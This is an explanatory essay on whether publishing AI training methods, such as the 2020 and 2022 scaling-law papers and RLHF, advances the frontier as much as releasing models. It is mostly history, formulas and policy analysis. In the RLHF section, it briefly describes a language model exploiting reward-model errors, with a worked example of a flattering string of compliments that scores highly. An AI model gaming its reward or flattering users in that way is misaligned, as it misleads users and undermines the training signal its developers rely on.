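# Does publishing AI training methods advance the frontier as much as releasing models?

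## How a publication can advance the AI frontier

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers release models, which people outside the company can then use through a product, a programming interface or a download. They also publish research, in papers, reports, posts and code that show how they built a model or how well a method worked. Either can advance the frontier, which is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given time, whether or not that model has been released. A developer can do one without the other, for example by publishing the method behind a model it holds back, or by selling access to a model while keeping the method secret.

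### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, its first and largest training stage, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. The usual measure of error on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The error is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

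A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on example answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result.

Much of the expense of developing a model goes to finding out which choices work. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' case studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and eight similar models, estimates that computing cost about $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and about $49 million for the whole project, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts. Both estimates are rough (the second could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million), but the difference between them is mostly spending on trial and error. A published method can spare other developers part of that spending.

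*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Claude's developer Anthropic, names training data, computation and improved algorithms as the three main ingredients of progress. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so some researchers track "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A publication can pass on methods, measurements and sometimes data, but not chips. In Rethink Priorities' case studies, access to computation was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise.

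### Four kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose an existence proof, a promising direction, a full training recipe or a usable model. These disclosures differ in how much work they leave to the recipient.

An existence proof gives evidence that something can be done but doesn't explain how. Examples include high scores on hard tests and public demonstrations. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. A rival who knows that a result is attainable can invest in it with much less fear of wasting money.

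Publishing a promising direction narrows the search further, because others learn which line of work is worth pursuing. The scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation, gave developers one such direction, which was to build larger models and train them on more text. A well-equipped rival may lack almost nothing else. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. They seem to have been delayed because they hadn't recognized how useful such models are and how predictable the benefits of scaling are.

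A training recipe is the full set of choices (data, algorithm, settings, order of steps) that lets others reproduce a model. Complete recipes are uncommon. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed that AI researchers often leave out the models, data or source code needed for straightforward replication, so most papers fall between a direction and a recipe.

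*Publication decisions for large language models*, which draws on the same case studies, estimates that disclosing every hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as the size of each adjustment) saves a replicator about 8% of the total computing cost, with a range from 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, took its settings for a 20-billion-parameter model from GPT-3 because it could not afford to search for its own, which probably saved it about two weeks. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have saved two months, and Meta's better-staffed laboratory two weeks. These figures are one researcher's best guesses at the value of each disclosure when most of the underlying ideas were already public, so disclosing a method that nobody else understood could be worth far more.

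People who receive a usable model can skip training, which helps those who want to apply the model more than those who want to build a better one. Freely downloadable models of GPT-3's class arrived about two years after GPT-3, by which time Google and DeepMind had privately built stronger ones. *Publication decisions for large language models* argues that publishing the weights earlier probably would not have changed much, because computation and talent were scarcer than knowledge of anyone's parameters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also expects shortages of talent, computation and data to limit how much open models speed up capabilities research. The first paper's judgement concerns GPT-3-class models, whose outputs were probably worth much less as training material than those of later systems.

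Releasing a model also discloses information about it. Anyone who tests the model can confirm that the result is possible. Rivals can collect its outputs in bulk and train their own models to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can also see the model's architecture and continue its training, although the weights alone do not reveal the training data or the failed experiments. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor that accelerated similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper and also offered it through a paid interface, so that publicity cannot be attributed to publication or release alone.

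Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities "even without publication". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Being cautious about demonstrations makes sense only if a demonstration can speed up rivals' work even when the methods are not published.

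A publication can advance the frontier even if it contains nothing new. Bostrom distinguishes the risks of sharing an idea or detailed data from an "attention hazard," in which someone points to a potent possibility that was already in the open literature. For example, when a leading laboratory reports that an old technique works at large scale, readers learn that the technique is worth pursuing.

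### Advancing the frontier and catching up

Helping other developers is not the same as moving the frontier, and the difference is easiest to see in dates. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the value of a discovery. A discovery, on this account, moves the arrival of information from a later time to an earlier one, and its value is the value of having the information sooner. The same reasoning gives a measure for publications:

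advance = T(without publication) − T(with publication)

Here T is the date the best model anywhere reaches a given capability. If a paper brings that date forward from June to March, the advance is three months. The same formula applies to a follower, a developer whose best model is behind the frontier, but T is then the date its own best model reaches the capability. In either case, we can observe the date only with the paper or without it, and must estimate the other.

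The frontier includes models that the public has never seen. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. The model had already advanced the frontier before those six months began. Future delays between development and release may be longer. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment.

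Suppose, with invented dates, that developer A leads and developer B follows. A found a better training method in 2030 and has used it privately. The capability in question is a score of 80% on a fixed set of hard problems, which A is on course to reach in January 2032. If A never published the method, B would work it out alone and reach 80% in April 2033. But A publishes it in March 2031.

If nothing else changes, B now reaches 80% in July 2032, nine months sooner than it would have. The best model still reaches 80% in January 2032, because that model is A's and A already knew the method it published. The frontier advances faster only if B overtakes A or pushes A to speed up. B might overtake A because the method works unusually well with data B already owns. Or A might start its next training run early because B is six months behind instead of the fifteen A expected.

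| Course of events | A reaches 80% | B reaches 80% | B's advance | Frontier's advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the method secret | January 2032 | April 2033 | – | – |
| A publishes, nothing else changes | January 2032 | July 2032 | 9 months | 0 |
| A publishes, B overtakes | January 2032 | November 2031 | 17 months | 2 months |
| A publishes and then hurries | October 2031 | July 2032 | 9 months | 3 months |

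The example assumes that A already had the method and that B keeps its later discoveries to itself. If a university or a follower had discovered and published the method, A could have adopted it too, and the frontier could have moved directly. According to Rethink Priorities, one of the main effects of diffusion is that the leading developer can progress faster by using knowledge that others share, so A may later benefit from others' improvements to a method it published.

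Competitive pressure on the leading developer is harder to date than the moment a rival overtakes it, but the pressure may matter more. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to have no more than a modest effect on the speed of AI development and gave greater weight to its effect on competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computation and data, and more of them are close to the front. A leader far ahead of its rivals can stop for, say, six months to finish work on controlling its system, but if rivals are close behind, a less careful developer could take the lead during that pause. On this argument, a publication can do harm by removing the leader's option to pause, even when it advances the frontier by close to zero months.

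Publishing can also slow progress. Bostrom cites an old economic argument, which he traces to Joseph Schumpeter, that firms invest in new ideas partly because they expect to profit from having them exclusively, so a rule or norm that forces them to share could reduce research spending. He finds the overall effect of such a general rule ambiguous, but thinks a single developer that chooses to be more open about basic research is more likely to speed progress somewhat.

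### Four questions for every case

Estimating how much a publication advanced the frontier requires knowing what the developer disclosed, who used it, how soon they used it, and what would have happened without it. These questions apply to every case from the scaling-law papers of 2020 onwards.

A paper's length is a poor guide to how much the developer disclosed. A long report may omit the one setting that matters, and a single graph may be enough to show which approach deserves a billion dollars. Whether a publication could have advanced the frontier depends on who used it, since a developer two years behind can gain a great deal without coming near the leader. Evidence of use comes mostly from followers that publish, because they often name the work they built on, while secretive ones don't reveal what they used.

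How soon others can use new research depends partly on when the developer publishes it. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat timing as a separate choice from what a developer releases and to whom. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, a stronger model, for about nine months. Both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though the case studies don't quantify the effect.

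The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that sceptics of restraint often argue that another group will develop and release the same thing if the motive is strong enough. This argument is strongest where there is multiple discovery, which *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines as two actors independently arriving at the same idea or result, probably in part because they drew on the same earlier work. Rethink Priorities judges that multiple discovery played little part in the case of GPT-3. It estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either the laws or a model as capable as GPT-3, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

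Those six months apply to followers, since OpenAI already had GPT-3. For the frontier, the case resembles the third row of the table. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If OpenAI had nothing better in private by then, DeepMind had overtaken it, and whatever part of DeepMind's speed came from OpenAI's disclosures counts as an advance of the frontier.

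Haggstrom points out an awkward consequence of measuring a paper's contribution by how much sooner a result arrives. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. If the proof would have taken another ten years without either group, the two papers together advanced it by ten years, but neither advanced it on its own, because the other would still have appeared that day. Similarly, if two laboratories publish the same method in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its own paper made no difference. To measure the advance, one has to ask what would have happened if neither had published.

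## The scaling-law papers of 2020 and 2022

In January 2020, ten researchers at OpenAI published formulas for predicting a language model's performance before training it. A team at DeepMind published a correction to those formulas in March 2022. DeepMind did not release the model it had built to test the correction, so other developers had only the paper to learn from. This makes the second paper an unusually clear example of publication without release.

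### What OpenAI measured

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. For each model they measured the loss, which is the error −ln p averaged over many tokens of text that the model had not seen in training, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

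Loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of a model's size multiplied its loss by the same factor. Data and computation showed the same pattern:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

L(D) = (Dc/D)^0.095

L(C) = (Cc/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the computation. Nc, Dc and Cc are constants that the team fitted to its measurements. Each formula applies when nothing else is in short supply, and the third also assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the available computation.

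The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 is 0.95), and ten times the computation lowers it by about 11%. But the loss fell very regularly, with trends that held over more than six orders of magnitude and no sign of levelling off. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

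Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter requires two operations to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. By their estimate, a developer with a hundred times the computation should make its model 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. They also recommended stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

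"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledges that it has no theory to explain its formulas. It also reports that the formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. At that point, the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss possible with the amount of training text, which grows only slowly as compute increases.

### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question using larger models. They trained more than 400, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. First they trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computation. Then they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within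 each, which traced a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted one formula to all the results:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

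All three methods indicated that model size and training data should grow roughly equally. The estimated exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times the computation should make the model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how the OpenAI team scheduled adjustments during training. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training proceeds, and the model does best when this schedule ends at the same time as the training. The OpenAI team used a schedule of the same length for every model, so its loss figures for short training came from partway through long runs, when the adjustments were still large. This made short training look worse than it was and helped tilt the fitted line towards larger models.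 The OpenAI team had compared several schedules on a model of 3 million parameters and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant". Many of its models were also very small, and the relation between computation and the best model size bends slightly as models grow. Later studies, summarized in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also examined OpenAI's parameter counts, which left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

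### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new rule by comparing its existing large model, Gopher, with a new one, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The last three rows below come from putting each model's N and D into the DeepMind formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
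| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Computation (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The two budgets are close enough for the comparison, and DeepMind's more detailed counts put Gopher's at 5.8 or 6.3 × 10^23 operations. Gopher was trained on too little text. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raised the loss by 0.03, but training on more text lowered it by almost 0.09.

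Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Chinchilla also needed less computation to run than Gopher because it had a quarter as many parameters.

DeepMind's formula also had a flaw. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fit also had margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the lead DeepMind authors confirmed that the fit was off because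 the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too soon. Rounding in the published values made the fit worse still.

The flaw has a large effect on the recommended division of the budget. Because C depends on N times D, making a model 1% larger on a fixed budget means giving it about 1% less text. The best division is where the gain from a larger model equals the loss from less text, so that α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the original values give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that DeepMind should have used much more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted values give 0.028 and 0.027, which nearly balance at the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used. The main advice survived the flaw because it also rested on the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found the advice robust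 to deliberate changes in the original analysis.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much computation OpenAI's mistake wasted. On the original fit, a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's computation. On the refit, it would have taken 47 billion parameters, 0.9 trillion tokens and about half the computation. At Gopher's scale, then, applying the 2022 paper's findings was equivalent to having roughly two to four times as much compute. Readers could not copy the numbers for every purpose, though. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that small choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

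### Who used the papers

OpenAI was the first developer to act on the 2020 results. The scaling-law paper's ten authors all co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, which appeared four months later. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI gave the smooth fall in loss as one reason to expect that a much bigger model would be better at learning a task from a few examples in its instructions.

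*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the advice to favour size with leading to models such as GPT-3. That is fair as a description of the research, but OpenAI did not need to publish its scaling-law paper to use the results. Anthropic, which several of that paper's authors later founded, dates the scaling laws to 2019 and describes the decision to train GPT-3 as "justified in part by these results". Keeping the formulas secret would not have delayed GPT-3.

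Publishing the papers can only have affected other developers. The table lists the large models that followed, with each model's size, training text and year of publication.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
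| LaMDA (2022) | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | Meta | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| LLaMA-7B (2023) | Meta | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the trend toward larger models to the 2020 paper and to GPT-3's training setup. They were well placed to know, since DeepMind, where they worked, had built one of those models, Gopher. DeepMind finished training Gopher eleven months after the 2020 paper but did not publish its account of the model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), for another year.

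Publishing the method also spread its mistake. For 26 months, developers who followed the best public advice put too much of their training compute into model size, which also made the models more expensive to run. But publication also helped DeepMind find the mistake. Because the OpenAI team had published its exponents and described its training runs, DeepMind could calculate the model size the old rule gave for 10^21 operations, about 4.7 billion parameters. DeepMind trained that model and one with 2.8 billion parameters, the size given by the new rule, and the smaller model performed better. If OpenAI had kept the rule private, outsiders could not have copied the error or corrected it.

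Meta made the clearest use of the 2022 paper eleven months later. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described their training approach as inspired by the Chinchilla scaling laws. Their largest model was almost the same size as Chinchilla, was trained on almost as much text, and took about 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors. It was competitive overall with Chinchilla and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, though a few points behind both on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the training computation. Better data and improvements to the network must account for some of that gain.

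Meta also went beyond DeepMind's advice. DeepMind had looked for the cheapest way to train a model of a given quality, but a developer with many users may spend more on running the model than on training it. That developer is better off training a small model for much longer than DeepMind recommended. Touvron and colleagues noted that DeepMind recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but that their own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. They released all their models to researchers, so many people could run a model that built on DeepMind's findings, which DeepMind had published without releasing a model.

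None of this moved the frontier directly, since LLaMA roughly matched a model DeepMind had trained a year earlier. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work by Google and by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that again found that size and data should grow roughly in proportion, with the best ratio depending on the quality of the text. DeepMind's paper would have affected the frontier most through OpenAI. If OpenAI learnt from it that it had been dividing its budget badly, and changed its plans for GPT-4, the paper brought the frontier forward. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI disclosed neither the size of GPT-4 nor how it trained it.

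### Did the papers start the race to scale?

Some critics accuse the 2020 paper's authors of setting off a race. Before the paper, a company that spent ten times as much on a language model was gambling. With the formulas, it could predict roughly how far the loss would fall, so publishing them made large investments easier to justify and drew competitors' attention to scale. The critics add that several of the authors said they were worried about the dangers of AI, and that people with that worry had good reason to keep such a result to themselves.

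The main idea was not new. Researchers had found power laws between performance and the amount of data as early as 2001, and *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) says the field had long recognized that more data generally helps. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They also pointed in the abstract to the importance of continued growth in computation. In September 2019, four months before the OpenAI paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which related error to both model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that its formula was similar to theirs and that it had appeared after they finished their own work. The relation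 between error, model size and data was therefore close to a multiple discovery, and withholding the OpenAI paper would have hidden very little of it.

Models were already growing quickly. According to Brown and colleagues, the largest transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion by early 2020. GPT-3 was ten times as large as that.

The earlier papers can support the critics as well as the defence. Anyone could read in 2017 that bigger systems improve predictably, but nobody responded by training a model of GPT-3's size. Perhaps OpenAI's paper added what was missing. It covered transformers over a much wider range and turned the observation into a plan for allocating a compute budget. It also removed an apparent obstacle. By Kaplan and colleagues' account, the Baidu team had found that data must grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues found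 that data could grow more slowly, which made very large models look feasible with the text that developers already had.

But GPT-3 itself better explains what changed people's minds. The 2020 paper measured loss and said that researchers still had to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. Four months later, Brown and colleagues reported results that were easier to appreciate. They tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found fairly smooth improvement on most tasks. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the largest model scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat systems that other researchers had trained specially for the task under the same conditions.

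Later developers' choices also suggest that they were copying GPT-3's successful example more than applying OpenAI's published formula. Megatron-Turing NLG had a compute budget about 2.7 times larger than GPT-3's. Scaling up GPT-3 to that budget with OpenAI's exponents would have given roughly 360 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens, but Microsoft and Nvidia chose 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. Gopher also has more parameters and fewer tokens than the formula implies, though the difference is smaller. Most of these developers seem to have kept GPT-3's figure of around 300 billion tokens and made the model as large as they could. Limits on hardware or on the supply of good text might explain some of this.

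Citations in later papers can't reliably separate the influence of the scaling-law paper from that of the GPT-3 paper. Touvron and colleagues cite the scaling-law paper for the discovery that large enough models learn from a few examples, but the GPT-3 paper tested this, which suggests that researchers were conflating the two papers by 2023.

Researchers also carried ideas from one lab to another. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, circulated a memo at DeepMind in favour of scaling up language models, and that DeepMind committed more resources after it saw GPT-3. If so, people at DeepMind, the follower most likely to overtake OpenAI, had heard the argument months before the 2020 scaling-law paper came out. Hao also reports that many large companies, including Google, did not commit fully until after the success of ChatGPT,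 nearly three years after the paper.

The evidence that the 2020 paper alone sped up other developers is weak. If OpenAI had held it back and still published GPT-3, they would have seen what GPT-3 could do, known the older power laws and had a good idea of what to try next. They would mainly have lacked the paper's advice on how to divide a compute budget, which was wrong. The case is stronger for the whole programme of finding the scaling laws, training GPT-3 and demonstrating it. Rethink Priorities estimates that the papers saved others about six months, but this covers the scaling laws and GPT-3 together, so the saving can't be attributed to the scaling laws alone. Attributing it to GPT-3 instead would not rule out publication as a cause, since the GPT-3 paper came out a month before the product.

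The 2022 paper attracts less criticism, though it probably gave competent developers more that they could use immediately. The best defence of publishing it is that those developers could have found the same result themselves. The largest runs in DeepMind's second method each took about one two-hundredth of the computation used to train Gopher, so any company able to train a model like Gopher could have run the experiment. Yet several such companies, DeepMind included, had trained oversized models before anyone published the correction. If DeepMind had kept the result secret, it might have had a year or more with up to four times the effective compute of a rival using the same machines.

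Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, have since moved towards more secrecy. While they were still at OpenAI, by Hao's account, Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. That restraint applied to models, and OpenAI still published the scaling-law paper. Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, which the other three co-founded with him. In 2023, Anthropic generally withheld its capabilities research, including work that makes large language models more efficient. The 2020 paper fits that description well because it worked out how to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, so the same policy would probably have prevented its publication.

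## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, had earlier helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI treated RLHF as safety research and published it in detail from 2017 onwards. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with the method, which set off a rush by its competitors. Because the first papers came years before the product, this case gives some idea of the separate effects of publication and release.

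### How RLHF works

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those choices into a score and trains the model to increase it.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to each new request, and paid labellers choose between them. From these choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs one number, r. Its loss on a single comparison is

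loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The loss is therefore the same −ln p as in pretraining, except that p is the probability the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains how air scatters sunlight, answer B lists three more questions about the sky, and the labeller prefers A. Early in training, the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The difference is −1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The training program adjusts the parameters to raise A's score and lower B's. Once A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.6, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

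Next comes reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes answers that score better than expected more likely. No person has to read these answers, so a fairly small number of human choices can guide a great deal of training. But the reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained only to raise r will end up exploiting them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

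R = r − β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

π is the probability that the language model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, and suppose that training has made answer A 20 times as likely as it was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, which leaves A with 1.10. Answer C is a string of compliments to the user, which the reward model wrongly scores at 2.0. If the language model would have to become 20,000 times as likely to write C, the penalty is 0.99 and C is left with 1.01. The penalty has made A the better choice, despite C's higher score.

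### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The first paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind that trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and did not involve language. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip, and people judged less than 1% of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014 on far simpler problems, and described their own contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks.

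Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it on 5,000 human choices, each between four continuations of a text, and people preferred its writing to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where after 60,000 choices the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also agreed with the labellers' choice of the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

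A year later the team had largely fixed this. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers and researchers now agreed on 77% of pairs. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage of feedback over imitation.

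*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., March 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask, producing the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of GPT-3 models. OpenAI used about 13,000 requests for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, most of them from its own customers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs to learn from.

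Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. For the largest model, the extra training by imitation and reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

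The labellers were judging how well each model did what the user wanted, so their preference does not show a hundredfold gain in capability. The small model lacked some of the large one's knowledge. RLHF by itself lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. The comparison also favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because many of the test requests came from people already using an earlier version of it. The result was similar, though, on requests written for GPT-3.

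Anthropic's first large study of the method, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), appeared a month later and supports the same conclusion. It describes models of up to 52 billion parameters that were updated about once a week with new human preference data. RLHF made the smaller models worse at standard tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no examples, but not when it contained some. This is what we would expect if RLHF mostly brings out abilities a model already has. RLHF advances the frontier less than the preference figures suggest, though it can make a frontier model far more useful to customers.

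Together these papers come close to a full training recipe, with the formulas, the settings and much practical advice about managing labellers. Ziegler and colleagues also released code, Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues released their data on helpfulness. By the spring of 2022, a follower with a good pretrained model had most of what it needed to use the method.

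Before ChatGPT, few other labs used RLHF, and the method seems to have spread mainly through people who had worked on it. Anthropic used it, but some of its founders had co-written the earlier papers. DeepMind used human feedback for GopherCite, a system that backs up its answers with quotations. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving had led OpenAI's work on applying RLHF to language models before he moved to DeepMind. Google, which had no such close connection, trained its chatbot LaMDA on people's ratings without reinforcement learning.

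### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a model. It published no new paper, but its announcement said that the training followed InstructGPT's, with slight differences in data collection. Readers of the March InstructGPT paper had therefore known the main method for almost nine months.

ChatGPT's release drew a far larger response than any of the papers had. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. According to Karen Hao, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and later merged the company's two AI laboratories, Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta's resources to catching up, and Chinese companies and investors began seriously funding very large models.

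So the product did far more than the papers to make companies want such a model, but the papers let companies that started in 2023 skip most of the work of getting RLHF right. That work had taken its inventors a long time. In 2017, Paul Christiano, the lead author on that year's paper, planned to have a version working on language models by the first half of 2018. His team finished its first project in 2019 and needed another year to solve the problem with summaries.

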